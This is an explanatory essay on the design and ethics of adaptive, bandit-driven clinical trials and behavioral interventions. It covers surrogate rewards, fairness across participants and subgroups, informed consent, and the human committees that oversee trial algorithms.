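The best-known warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them expecting this to prevent deaths. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly and kept those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients, with equal odds, to the drug or a placebo.

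In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving the two drugs because too many patients taking them were dying. Debra Echt and colleagues published the final count in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

CAST did not use an adaptive algorithm, but suppose Thompson sampling had set each patient's odds of getting the drug, with suppression of extra beats as the reward. If eight of the first ten patients on a drug had their extra beats suppressed, compared with one of the first ten on placebo, the next patient would have had a 99.9 percent chance of getting the drug. At CAST's death rates, only about one of those 20 patients would have died within ten months, so the early data would have given no reason for concern.

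If the algorithm had given the drugs to 90 percent of CAST's 1,498 patients, about 118 would have died instead of 89. The placebo group would have had about 150 patients and five deaths, so the investigators would also have needed longer to establish that the drugs were killing people.

Extra beats did predict death, but that was not enough to make suppressing them a safe reward. Caria, Gordon and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, give two conditions under which an algorithm that raises a short-term outcome will also raise the long-term one:

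1. Among similar people with the same short-term result, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term result.
2. A better short-term result goes with a better expected long-term result, for every kind of person.

The CAST drugs did not meet the first condition because they could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms, a harm that a count of extra beats does not capture. Researchers can check this condition only if they have both outcomes for people who received the treatment, and for a new treatment they rarely have both until the trial is over.

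### Job seekers in Jordan

Caria and colleagues, a team made up mostly of economists, had a milder version of the same problem. They worked with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, on a program for people looking for work in three Jordanian cities. Between February and November 2019 they enrolled 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians. Each person got one of four options:

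- a cash grant of 65 dinars (about $92), meant for the costs of looking for work but free to spend on anything;
- information about job interviews and workers' legal rights;
- a "nudge", consisting of a calendar for planning a job search, with text-message reminders;
- no help beyond the four dinars and short flyer that everyone received.

The researchers used a modified form of Thompson sampling. With probability 0.2, the algorithm picked one of the four options at random with equal odds, and otherwise it followed Thompson's rule. Each option's chance of being picked therefore stayed between 5 and 85 percent. The algorithm did this separately for 16 groups defined by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience, and its statistical model used information from the other groups when making estimates for small ones.

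The reward was whether the person had wage work six weeks later. Everyone had a 25 percent chance of each option for the first six weeks of the program, before there were any results.

At six weeks, none of the three kinds of help had made a detectable difference to employment. The algorithm favored the nudge at first, then shifted away from it after the 20th week. By the end, it was assigning the four options in similar proportions overall. Assignment was most uneven among less educated Syrian women who had never held a job, almost 60 percent of whom got cash in the final week. Under the modified rule, that means the algorithm estimated a probability of a little under 70 percent that cash was best for them. Caria and colleagues estimate that, across the whole trial, adaptive assignment raised six-week employment by only 0.2 percentage points compared with equal odds.

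The later surveys looked quite different. The table shows Caria and colleagues' estimates for the Syrian refugees.

| | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, no extra help | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Added by cash (points) | +1.3 | +5.2 | +3.8 |
| Added by information (points) | −0.4 | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Added by the nudge (points) | +0.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |

At four months, cash had raised refugees' employment by about 70 percent and earnings by 65 percent. No option had a detectable effect on the Jordanians' employment. Before the results came in, the aid organization's staff predicted that cash would work best, although those based in Jordan greatly overestimated the effects of all three kinds of help.

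Caria and colleagues suggest that cash only appeared to work slowly because of how participants were interviewed. One interviewer, whom the participants had never met, made all the six-week calls and asked only about wage work. The later calls came from the aid worker who had enrolled each person. Refugees probably trusted the aid worker more and were readier to mention informal jobs.

The control group's figures support this explanation. Employment among Syrians who got no extra help more than tripled between the first two surveys, which were less than three weeks apart. A slow effect of cash cannot explain that increase. The algorithm may have been rewarded more for whether refugees would tell a stranger on the telephone that they had a job than for whether they had one.

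The researchers then simulated the trial with two-month employment as the reward. Without any help, 11.2 percent of participants would have had work. Assigning treatments with equal odds would have raised that to 12.4 percent, and the adaptive rule would have raised it to 13.4 percent. The adaptive rule would have nearly doubled the gain from equal odds, adding about one more person in work for every 100 enrolled. The simulation treats the trial's own estimates as the true effects, so its results may be somewhat optimistic.

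Two-month employment would not have been an ideal reward either. At two months, information looked almost as good as cash, so the algorithm would have assigned many refugees to it, but by four months the effect of information had shrunk to half that of cash. Rewarding four-month employment would have avoided this, but the algorithm could not have started adjusting the assignment odds until June, more than a third of the way through enrollment.

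Caria and colleagues also checked their first condition after the fact. Among the Syrians, cash raised four-month employment by 3.8 points, and 3.7 points of that remained when they compared people with the same six-week result, so almost none of the benefit had shown up in the six-week survey. They conclude that the six-week measure was not systematically misleading but was not very informative. The evidence that it was not very informative is stronger. A joint test of all three kinds of help gave a p-value of 0.08, which is weak reassurance that the condition held.

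They suggest that future designers combine several early measurements that together predict the long-term outcome. This should capture more of a treatment's effect than a single survey question, but it requires older data that include the long-term outcome. A new treatment can still help or do harm in ways that none of the early measurements reflect.

Even a perfect measure of employment would have missed a benefit of the program. Two months afterward, cash had improved the Jordanians' scores on an index of well-being without helping them find work, and an algorithm rewarded only for employment would not count that improvement. Caria and colleagues left such benefits out of the reward because they did not know how to weigh them against a job. A member of the team has since worked on an algorithm that tries to learn how participants themselves weigh different outcomes.

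### Prompts to brush your teeth

In Jordan, the algorithm chose a treatment for each person only once. Health apps choose for the same person many times, and one choice can change how the person responds to the next. A phone notification may work today but make the person more likely to ignore tomorrow's.

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease, which works with an electric toothbrush that records how they brush. An hour before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, a contextual bandit decides whether to send an encouraging prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, describe how they chose its reward. The aim was good brushing, which they measured as

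quality = the smaller of (seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard) and 180.

Dentists recommend two minutes. The cap of 180 seconds keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for longer and longer.

Brushing quality alone would have been a poor reward. The designers assumed that a prompt could only help, or at worst do nothing, for the brushing session that followed. A bandit considers only the immediate result, so on that assumption it would never have a reason to hold back. More elaborate algorithms can estimate how today's choice affects later ones, but the designers doubted that a small, noisy trial would give them enough data. They subtracted a cost instead:

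reward = quality − cost.

The cost is zero if the app sends no prompt. If it does send one, the 2022 design adds up two penalties:

- The first applies if the person has been brushing well (a recent average above 111 seconds) and has received prompts at more than half of recent decision times.
- The second applies if the person has received prompts at more than 80 percent of recent decision times, however well they brush.

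"Recent" means the past week, with later days counting for more. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same formula for the reward in the trial itself.

Suppose someone has been averaging 115 seconds and has received prompts at 60 percent of recent decision times. With a prompt this person would brush for 117 seconds, and without one for 113. If quality were the reward, the prompt would win by four seconds. If the first penalty is 20, sending a prompt earns 97 and not sending one earns 113. As the algorithm collects results like these, it becomes less likely to send prompts to people in that situation. (The 20 is invented for the example.)

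The reward deliberately differs from the goal. Trella and colleagues still judged each version of the algorithm by total brushing quality and used the penalties only to help it learn. They expected an algorithm trained on the distorted reward to produce better brushing than one trained on brushing quality alone. This corrects the bandit's short-sightedness as long as the penalties are about right, but the designers had little evidence for setting them. Their two earlier data sets covered 45 people, none of whom had ever received a prompt. Experts chose the thresholds, and the team set the size of the penalties by testing them on simulated users. The team also had to assume how much prompts would annoy those users.

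### What the Oralytics algorithm learned

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The trial lasted 70 days for each person, with 140 decisions per patient. A software fault spoiled the data of seven patients, so the analysis covers the other 72.

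The shortage of data and the need for a trial that others could replicate led to several design decisions. The algorithm used one model for everybody and updated it every Sunday from all participants' results. It turned its estimates into odds through a smooth curve, which made the odds less sensitive to chance. When the software failed, backup rules fixed in advance took over.

Pooling everyone's data was meant to speed up learning enough to make up for treating different people alike. In simulations based on the trial, brushing quality averaged 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned about each person separately. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is too small to matter for dental health.

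They then tested whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help or only appeared to because of random variation. They defined 16 situations by time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each one, they ran the algorithm in 500 simulated trials where prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared its estimates with those from the real trial.

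Three of the situations show the range of results:

- In the evening, for people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, the algorithm learned that prompts worked. The reruns did not produce this pattern by chance.
- In the morning, for people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts nearly half the time and had opened the app, it learned that prompts did not work. This also held up.
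- In the morning, for poor brushers who had received prompts nearly half the time and had not opened the app, it seemed to have learned that prompts worked. The reruns often produced the same pattern with no real effect behind it.

Anyone who looked only at the algorithm's rising estimates would have believed the third result as readily as the first. The second result also needs care, because the algorithm learned from rewards with the designers' penalty already subtracted, and that penalty falls mainly on people who brush well and get many prompts. Some of what it learned about good brushers may therefore reflect the penalty rather than how people brushed.

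The re-analysis does not show whether the prompts improved anyone's brushing, which Trella and colleagues left to a separate, preplanned analysis. The trial also had no comparison group without the algorithm. A follow-up trial has one. Tundra Space's copy of its registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists 230 participants and dates from January 2026 to September 2027. One group gets the coaching in addition to standard instruction, and the main outcome, according to Veeva's copy of the entry, is how closely people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks. Brushing is itself a surrogate for healthy teeth, though one with far better support than extra heartbeats had.

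In a related trial, the reward was further from the goal. MiWaves is an app meant to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, and 122 of them used it for 30 days in 2024. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that its algorithm was rewarded for engagement with the app and the strategies it suggested. Engagement is easy to record every day, and the app can hardly help people who ignore it. But someone who has cut down on cannabis may have less reason to open the app, which would lower the algorithm's reward.

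### When the average hides harm

A reward can measure the right outcome and still lead the algorithm to favor the wrong treatment for some patients, because most adaptive rules compare treatments by their average results. Suppose the outcome is a quality-of-life score from 0 to 100, and four in five patients are robust while one in five is frail. On treatment A, robust patients average 70 and frail patients average 20. On treatment B, robust patients average 60 and frail patients average 40. The overall averages are 60 for A and 56 for B, so the algorithm favors A for everyone, even though frail patients score 20 points lower on A than on B, on average.

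Baldi Antognini and colleagues propose rules that use the whole spread of results for each treatment. Before the trial, its researchers choose a score, such as the share of patients who do better than some critical level, or the level that the worst-off fifth of patients fail to reach. The algorithm scores each treatment on the results so far and uses the scores to set the odds of assigning a patient to each one. If one treatment is better at every level of outcome, any reasonable score will rank it first, but otherwise the ranking depends on which score the researchers chose.

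In one example, the first of two treatments has the higher average result, 0.5 against 0.3, but its results vary much more. The worst-off fifth of patients end up below −0.76 on the first treatment and below −0.12 on the second, and 63 percent of patients have a result above zero on the first, compared with 73 percent on the second. Under the simplest version of the allocation rule, the long-run chance of getting the first treatment is 55 percent if the odds depend on average results and about 35 percent if they depend on results for the worst-off fifth. In another example, three treatments have the same average and the same variance, but the chance of a very bad result is 4 percent on one, zero on another and 10 percent on the third. A rule based on averages would have no basis for favoring any of them.

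Choosing the right score does not help if the algorithm estimates it badly. Baldi Antognini and colleagues give a case in which the second of two treatments is better on the chosen score, but a rule that assumes results follow a bell curve ranks it worse, no matter how much data it collects. Their method avoids this error because it assumes no shape for the results, but this leaves it with less information in a small trial. With 30 patients on an arm, the result for the worst-off fifth depends on about six people.

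These scores protect the worst-off by changing everyone's odds. In the example with frail patients, a score based on the lowest fifth would favor B, which would leave each robust patient ten points worse off. A contextual bandit could do better by giving A to robust patients and B to frail ones, raising the overall average to 64. But the researchers would have to know in advance that frailty matters, record it, and enroll enough frail patients to learn from. The score needs none of this, so it is most useful when nobody knows who is at risk. Statistics cannot determine how much robust patients should give up, and Baldi Antognini and colleagues accept that different medical aims can legitimately lead to different rankings.

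### Adding safety to the reward

Early drug trials have a related problem, because the dose that works best is often also the one with the worst side effects. In the usual version of Thompson sampling, the reward is efficacy and the side effects have no influence on the odds. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, run two Thompson samplers side by side, one for efficacy and one for safety. For each new participant, the computer draws a plausible efficacy and a plausible safety for every dose and combines them as

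w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers set beforehand. The combined scores then set the odds as in ordinary Thompson sampling.

Kanrar and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of 200 people, each comparing a placebo with three doses. The sampler that considered only efficacy did best on efficacy but worse on safety than equal randomization. It assigned most people to the high dose because that dose's poor safety didn't affect their chance of receiving it. The sampler that weighted efficacy and safety equally had the best safety results and roughly matched the efficacy-only sampler on overall benefit, but did somewhat worse on efficacy.

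The result depends on w, the weight given to efficacy relative to safety. In the main scenario of Kanrar and colleagues, the high dose improves efficacy over placebo by an average of 0.725 and the medium dose by 0.475. Their formulas imply that the high dose lowers the safety score by an average of 0.6 and the medium dose by 0.1. When w is 1/2, the medium dose has the higher combined score, 0.19 against 0.06. The high dose scores higher once w exceeds 2/3. Kanrar and colleagues note that cancer specialists may accept more risk for a larger benefit than dermatologists would, and they suggest using evidence from earlier trials to set w. Setting w in advance lets other people examine the trade-off as a number before anyone enrolls, though whether it is the right number remains a matter of judgment.

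The method also mainly protects the people inside the trial. In the simulations, the dose with the highest efficacy goes on to the next, larger trial regardless of safety, although Kanrar and colleagues say a combined score could be used for this choice too. Even inside the trial, they recommend that every dose keep at least a 10 percent chance of being assigned, so some people would still get a dose that the safety sampler ranks last.

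Even with a safety score, the algorithm needs quick results. The simulations assume that each person's results are in by the time ten more people have enrolled. Many side effects appear that fast, but the deaths in CAST occurred over months. If an early trial had put 50 people on one of CAST's drugs and 50 on placebo, about four people on the drug and two on placebo would have died within ten months. That difference is too small to have changed the assignment odds much.

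## Who bears the cost of learning, and what are participants told?

An adaptive trial uses results from people who enrolled earlier to shift the odds of getting each treatment. Suppose 40 percent of patients recover on the better treatment and 20 percent on the worse one. The first participant has even odds of getting either treatment, which gives a 30 percent chance of recovery. If the odds have reached 80:20 in favor of the better treatment by the end, the last participant has a 36 percent chance, solely because of enrolling later. Berry treats this as a general principle of learning from patients: "it is always better to delay getting a disease".

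### Is it unfair to the first participants?

Scott Saxman thought it unfair that adaptive trials tend to treat later participants better, because early and late participants are "otherwise equal". Christopher Palmer replied that treating later patients better is "what medical progress is all about anyway". Sim discusses both views and rejects the comparison with ordinary progress, because nobody decides when people fall ill, but investigators do choose a trial's design and so have to justify the differences it creates.

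The contrast is less sharp than Sim suggests. Investigators also decide when a trial with fixed odds ends, and that decision creates the jump Pullman and Wang described between the prospects of the trial's last participant and those of the first patient treated afterwards. An adaptive rule makes this change gradually during the trial.

Sim also considers the philosopher John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes any outcome it produces fair. Adaptive odds seem to meet this standard, because the same rule gives each person the odds that the evidence supports at the time. Sim still thinks the unequal prospects need a separate justification.

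The best available argument for adaptive assignment is that early participants lose nothing compared with an ordinary trial. Legocki, Meurer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* that people who enroll before any adaptation get neither extra benefit nor extra harm. Fixing the odds at 1:1 would take six points from the last participant in the example without giving the first one anything, so it is hard to call that fairer.

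This defense does not cover people who arrive while chance results have tilted the odds toward the worse treatment, since a coin toss would have given them a better chance of getting the better one. It also does not change the fact that early participants take risks to produce knowledge that mostly helps others. In a chronic illness, researchers can partly make up for this by offering everyone the better treatment after the trial, but they cannot do this for participants who have died.

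### The incentive to wait

Anyone who understands the allocation rule has a reason to enroll late. One researcher interviewed for *Ethics of Adaptive Designs for Randomized Controlled Trials* (Chongwe, Ali and colleagues, 2023) said that a self-interested patient should first ask how close the study is to finishing, because "you basically want to be the last patient".

The benefit of waiting to join a trial depends on the disease. In the example, joining when the odds reach 80:20 instead of at the start adds six points to the chance of recovery. Someone with slowly progressing arthritis might lose one point by waiting six months, for a net gain of five. Someone having a stroke cannot wait. Legocki and colleagues worked with specialists in neurological emergencies, who rarely raised the issue because patients with conditions such as cardiac arrest cannot delay treatment to get better odds.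 They thought cancer patients were also unlikely to delay.

Ordinary trials also give patients a reason to wait, since those who hold out until the end may get the better treatment with certainty. Adaptive trials add a reason to join late, because the odds shift only after other people have enrolled. Sim notes that sicker patients often cannot wait and that only people who understand the rule can exploit it. The sickest and least informed patients would then do more of the early enrolling.

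That would also damage the evidence. If healthier patients wait to enroll until their odds of getting the better treatment improve, recovery rates will rise over the trial for reasons unrelated to treatment. The adaptive rule would then have created a time trend, which analysts would have to correct for like any other.

### Small groups

A person can also join a trial late, when the algorithm still has little data on people like them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients also have kidney disease. Among the other 900, 60 percent recover on treatment A and 40 percent on B. Among those with kidney disease, 30 percent recover on A and 50 percent on B.

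To keep the arithmetic simple, the algorithm in this example splits the first 100 patients equally between the treatments, then gives everyone else the treatment with more recoveries. It can run one test for all patients together or a separate 100-patient test in each group. The table shows the expected recoveries.

| Method | Majority (900 people) | Minority (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds throughout | 450 | 40 |
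| One algorithm for everyone | about 523 | about 32 |
| A separate algorithm for each group | about 527 | 40 |
| Each group's better treatment from the start | 540 | 50 |

The single algorithm picks A about 95 percent of the time, because nine in ten of its results come from the majority. The minority ends up worse off than if there had been no algorithm. With separate algorithms, the majority's test ends after a ninth of the group has enrolled, but the minority's test takes the whole group, so all its members are in effect early participants. Compared with the ideal, the majority loses about 1.5 recoveries per 100 people and the minority loses ten.

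A shorter test would help the minority patients in the trial. With 40 of them in the test instead of 100, the algorithm would have about a one in ten chance of choosing the wrong treatment for the rest, but the group could expect about 45 recoveries. Later minority patients outside the trial would be worse off, because their doctors would have weaker evidence about which treatment to use.

Using other groups' results to help estimate each group's response, as the Jordan trial did, speeds up learning when groups respond alike. When they respond differently, it pulls a small group's estimates toward the majority's, and the algorithm has little data to detect the error.

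Bandit theory shows that some of this burden is unavoidable. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that performs well whatever the true recovery rates are must keep giving some people the worse treatment. Over a long run, their number grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of people treated. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the minimum burden per person is lower in larger groups. It is about six times as high in a group of 100 as in a group of 900, if the treatments are equally hard to tell apart in both. This figure is only a rough guide at these sizes, because the theorem concerns long runs.

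Sharing data between groups does not always benefit everyone. In 2018, Manish Raghavan and colleagues showed that in a standard model of contextual bandits, one group's presence can lower another's rewards, and that in some cases no algorithm can avoid this.

Jackie Baek and Vivek Farias studied in 2021 how groups that share what they learn should divide the burden of learning it. They proved that the algorithms with the lowest total regret can be extremely unfair. Suppose a new treatment cures 35 percent of patients in each of two groups, though nobody knows this yet. The first group's usual treatment cures 40 percent and the second group's cures 60 percent. Each test of the new treatment means 0.05 fewer expected recoveries in the first group and 0.25 fewer in the second. The first group also needs roughly 25 times as many tests, because 35 is much harder to tell from 40 than from 60. The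 total loss is therefore smallest when every test is run in the first group, which has the worse existing treatment, and the second group uses the results. The first group then loses as many expected recoveries as it would have alone, and the second group loses none.

Baek and Farias propose using a rule from bargaining theory to divide the benefit of learning together. The rule compares the recoveries each group loses during learning with the number it would have lost by learning alone. They found that this increases the total loss only to a limited extent. A designer who wants a fair division has to build it into the algorithm, because an algorithm that counts only total recoveries will not produce one.

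### The therapeutic misconception

Whether these costs are acceptable depends partly on whether participants understand what they are joining, and many do not. In the 1980s Paul Appelbaum and colleagues coined the term "therapeutic misconception" for the belief that a trial chooses each participant's treatment for their own good, as a doctor would, when it actually assigns treatments by chance in order to compare them.

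Meurer, Lewis and Berry wanted to bring trials closer to what volunteers already believe about them, and called adaptive designs a partial remedy. In the opening of their article, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Viewpoints* (2012), they argue that trials rarely try to improve their participants' outcomes as a group and that any benefit to an individual is a chance effect of randomization.

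Sim replies that the misconception is about individual care, which adaptive odds do not provide. The algorithm adjusts the odds based on how earlier participants did on average, and a random draw still decides each person's treatment. Sim thinks adaptive odds may deepen the confusion because a weighted draw sounds less like chance than a coin toss, and people who hear that the odds follow the results may think the researchers are tailoring treatment to them. Participants may also give too much weight to provisional results, a related error called therapeutic misestimation.

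The two sides are discussing different beliefs that a participant may hold. One is that the trial is meant to help the people in it, and adaptive odds make that somewhat truer. The other is that somebody chose this treatment for this patient, which is still false under Thompson sampling or an urn design. A contextual bandit is a less clear case because it uses the patient's characteristics, though it still draws the treatment at random.

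The benefit to participants is also small. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, undamped Thompson sampling raised a participant's average chance of recovery by only 2.5 percentage points, and the most cautious rules raised it by half a point. Someone who joins mainly for a better chance of recovery is therefore still mostly mistaken. Legocki and colleagues mention a study in which more people agreed to join a hypothetical trial when it used adaptive allocation. If those people overestimated the benefit, the misconception partly explains their extra willingness to join.

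### What trial experts say

Legocki and colleagues surveyed 53 of the 64 people involved in a US government project to design five adaptive trials for neurological emergencies, and held small group discussions with some of them in 2011. The 53 were 22 academic clinicians, 20 officials, patient advocates and others, six consultant statisticians and five academic statisticians. They rated their agreement with statements about ethical advantages and disadvantages from 0 to 100.

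The consultant and academic statisticians gave opposite ratings on five of six questions. The consultants saw definite advantages for society and no definite disadvantages for patients, while the academics saw few advantages and probable or definite disadvantages for patients. One academic complained that early and late participants would be treated differently. Another expected informed consent to be "a mess", because the form would have to explain how people's chances of getting each treatment would change. The clinicians and the officials' group fell in between, closer to the consultants.

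The opposing groups had five and six people, so the ratings show that experts disagree but not how many hold each view. The consultants specialized in designing such trials. About ten respondents were also investigators on the project, and the paper's co-authors include Meurer, Lewis and Berry. Lewis and Berry, who had the most experience of adaptive trials, reported that consent had not been noticeably harder to obtain in those trials.

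Chongwe and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers in bioethics, epidemiology, biostatistics and medicine. Most thought efficiency and possible benefit to participants were the main reasons to use adaptive trials. About half thought the added complexity could threaten participants' autonomy, but that researchers could overcome this. One argued instead that adaptive trials respect autonomy because they do not ignore what earlier participants have revealed. Another said that if consent required people to really understand a study, "we should just shut down the entire research enterprise". A third would not tell people the odds at all, only that the study tries to treat as many people as possible in the right way.

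The remark exaggerates a real problem. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies and found that about a quarter of participants did not understand that they could withdraw at any time, which is much simpler to understand than a changing probability of getting each treatment.

Neither Legocki's survey nor Chongwe's interviews sampled people who had taken part in an adaptive trial, and the evidence on wording comes from ordinary trials. In *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* (2024), Shiely, Murphy and colleagues found that participants sometimes disliked descriptions of randomization they said they understood, especially those that referred to gambling or luck. This makes such references, which are among the most obvious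 ways to explain shifting odds, a poor choice.

### What the form has to say

Sim, drawing partly on Saxman, says participants in an adaptive trial need to understand that the odds of getting each treatment may change, and that they may still get the one currently doing worse. They also need to know that the final results may reverse the early ones, and that the first participants' odds rest on almost no evidence. Hey would add that shifting the odds toward the treatment that is doing better does not necessarily make the trial more likely to benefit the person who joins it. The consent form should also name the outcome used to adjust the odds, since a participant may care about other outcomes too.

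Sim doubts that most people could take all this in, but it doesn't require a long text:

> A computer will pick your treatment by chance, not to suit you. Your chance of getting each treatment depends only on how many earlier participants were alive after 30 days. If you are among the first to join, the chances will be even. Later, they may strongly favor one treatment, but you could still get the other. The treatment that looks better now may turn out to be worse. We will not tell you the current chances, because that would reveal results that are not yet reliable. You can have the usual treatment without joining.

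Such a passage is no harder to understand than much of what consent forms already contain, though researchers would have to test whether patients understand it. The form for a contextual bandit would need to explain more.

Trials that add and drop treatments need more than one consent conversation. At a meeting summarized by the MRCT Center (2023), a clinical trials policy group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, one attendee described a plan with two consent forms. The first explains the general design before people are assigned a treatment, and the second explains the risks, benefits and alternatives of the treatment they were assigned. People then don't have to read about treatments they will never get. But those who dislike their assignment can refuse at the second stage, which may make the groups less comparable. The newborn trials ran a similar risk, but parents of babies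 in the control group never saw any consent form.

### Can researchers disclose the current odds?

The sentence in the sample form that withholds the current chances of getting each treatment is the most open to challenge. Sim argues that results persuasive enough to change those chances are presumably persuasive enough to tell people about, including those already in the trial, whose consent may now rest on outdated information.

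Sim also describes how disclosure would affect the trial. People who learned they were on the treatment that was behind might drop out or lose heart, which would bias the comparison. Doctors who knew which treatment was ahead might judge outcomes differently, or steer particular patients toward or away from the study. Publishing the odds of getting each treatment would also let chronically ill patients delay enrolling until the odds favored the leading one.

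Under Thompson sampling, anyone who knows the odds of assignment also knows the interim result, because a 76 percent chance of getting A means a 76 percent probability that A is better. If the odds are damped, anyone who knows the rule can still recover that probability. In the six-patient example, setting the power c to 1/2 lowered the chance of getting A to 64 percent. The ratio of 64 to 36 is about 1.78, and squaring it gives odds of about 3.16 to 1, which is a probability of 76 percent.

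Even when the odds are kept secret, participants in an unblinded trial can guess which treatment is ahead from the one they get. Suppose the form says that the odds may have reached 80:20 in favor of whichever treatment is ahead. A participant who gets A can reasonably infer that A is probably ahead, and one who gets B can infer the same about B. At those odds, the inference is right for four people in five. The fifth gets the trailing treatment and is falsely reassured, despite having read an accurate form and reasoned well. The form should therefore warn that the treatment a person gets is not a reliable sign of which one is ahead.

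Researchers can disclose the updating rule and any limits on the odds in advance without revealing any results. They can also ask people to agree not to be told the current odds. One of Chongwe's respondents compared this kind of warning to accepting a website's terms and conditions, and took only a little comfort from it. But ordinary trials also withhold their interim results, and participants who agree to that have accepted a stated condition, unlike the Harvard parents, who did not know that researchers were withholding anything.

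Participants' consent can reasonably cover results that leave informed doctors divided. It is much harder to argue that it covers results that would lead every informed doctor to advise against one of the treatments. At that point, telling new participants the odds would be a poor substitute for closing that arm of the trial. Participants cannot know when the trial has reached that point, so their consent depends on someone who sees the results and has the authority to act on them.

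## Who oversees the algorithm during a trial, and what can they stop?

Participants in an adaptive trial cannot see the results that set their odds of getting each treatment, so they depend on people who can. In a hypothetical trial, doctors compare two drugs, A and B, in 300 adults with severe pneumonia. They care most about 30-day survival, but they want the odds to adjust sooner, so the algorithm's reward is whether a patient can breathe without extra oxygen by day seven.

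### From protocol to final analysis

The trial's statisticians write the allocation rule into the trial protocol. The first 60 patients have an equal chance of getting either treatment. After every 30 patients, a computer recalculates the odds by Thompson sampling, but neither treatment's chance can go above 80% or below 20%. The protocol also sets the prior, the evidence needed to end the trial early, and the method of the final analysis.

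Before anyone enrolls, the statisticians simulate the trial thousands of times. In some runs the drugs are identical, which shows how often the trial would produce a false winner. In others, one drug is better, recovery rates drift or results arrive late. Simulations like these showed that Thall and Wathen's rule had a 9 percent error rate under the usual test. A team that finds such a fault can raise its standard of proof and simulate the trial again. But the simulations reflect only what the statisticians program into them. If the program assumes that patients who come off oxygen early are more likely to live, more runs won't reveal a drug for which this is false.

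The ethics committee reviews the protocol and the consent form. Any member can do some of the arithmetic. In the worst case, the algorithm favors the worse drug at 80:20 from the 61st patient onward, and 222 of the 300 patients get it, compared with 150 under an even split. If that drug cures ten fewer people in every hundred, about seven more patients fail to recover. Colin Begg doubts that research ethicists have the "bandwidth" to assess technical features of a design. In their rejoinder, Baas and colleagues answer that ethicists and statisticians should work together more closely, and that the difficulty does not justify sticking with inferior designs.

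A regulator must also agree before doctors can test an unapproved drug. Once the trial is running, a small team kept separate from the treating doctors receives the outcomes, runs the algorithm and enters the new odds of getting each drug into a central computer. The doctors learn only which drug the next patient will get. Baas and colleagues call this separation a firewall, and they list its possible failure as a drawback of adaptive designs, because someone has to analyze the data more often.

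The data monitoring committee sees results for each drug, including deaths and side effects that the algorithm doesn't use. It advises the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The sponsor may decline the advice, as Ware's team at Harvard did with its outside reviewers' advice. After the last results are in, the analysts do the planned analysis, using a record of each patient's chances of being assigned each drug.

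| Who | What they see during the trial | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their own treatment, unless the trial hides it | Their own participation |
| Treating doctors | Their own patients | One patient's treatment |
| Team running the algorithm | All the outcomes it uses, and the live odds | The software, if it fails |
| Data monitoring committee | Results and side effects for each drug | Nothing directly, since it only recommends |
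| Sponsor | The committee's recommendations | The whole trial |
| Ethics committee | Reports of serious problems | The trial, by suspending its approval |
| Regulator | Reports of serious harm | The trial, by ordering a hold |

### Why the odds stay secret

The live odds show which drug is ahead, and other adaptations can reveal results too. Suppose a trial planned to enroll 400 patients to detect a ten-point difference, and its published rule adjusts that number based on the difference observed so far. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If the organizers announce a new target of 625, any statistician can work out that the drug is eight points ahead.

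The FDA, the US drug regulator, advises sponsors to keep investigators and participants from learning about changes to a trial's planned enrollment. After an increase, a sponsor could tell the hospitals only that the trial has not yet reached its enrollment target, according to *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*.

Upcoming assignments are harder to keep secret when the odds change, because past assignments can reveal the current odds. If doctors can see which drug each patient gets, a hospital might notice that eight of its last ten patients got drug A. Drug A goes to eight or more patients in ten about 5 percent of the time at even odds, but 68 percent of the time at 80:20. A doctor who correctly concludes that the odds are 80:20 can guess the next assignment four times in five, which is closer to the old practice of alternating treatments than to a coin toss.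 Identical-looking pills prevent this, but a treatment like ECMO can't be disguised that way.

The secrecy also prevents doctors, participants and the ethics committee from objecting to lopsided odds during the trial. Only the monitoring committee and the team behind the firewall know enough to object.

### Can a monitoring committee carry such a design?

Monitoring committees are older than most adaptive trials. Hamasaki and Evans (2023), in lecture slides on trial design, name the Coronary Drug Project as one of the first trials to use such a committee. The trial compared five cholesterol-lowering treatments with a placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. Its investigators stopped three of the treatments early, relying on the judgment of people who could see the data on deaths rather than on an algorithm.

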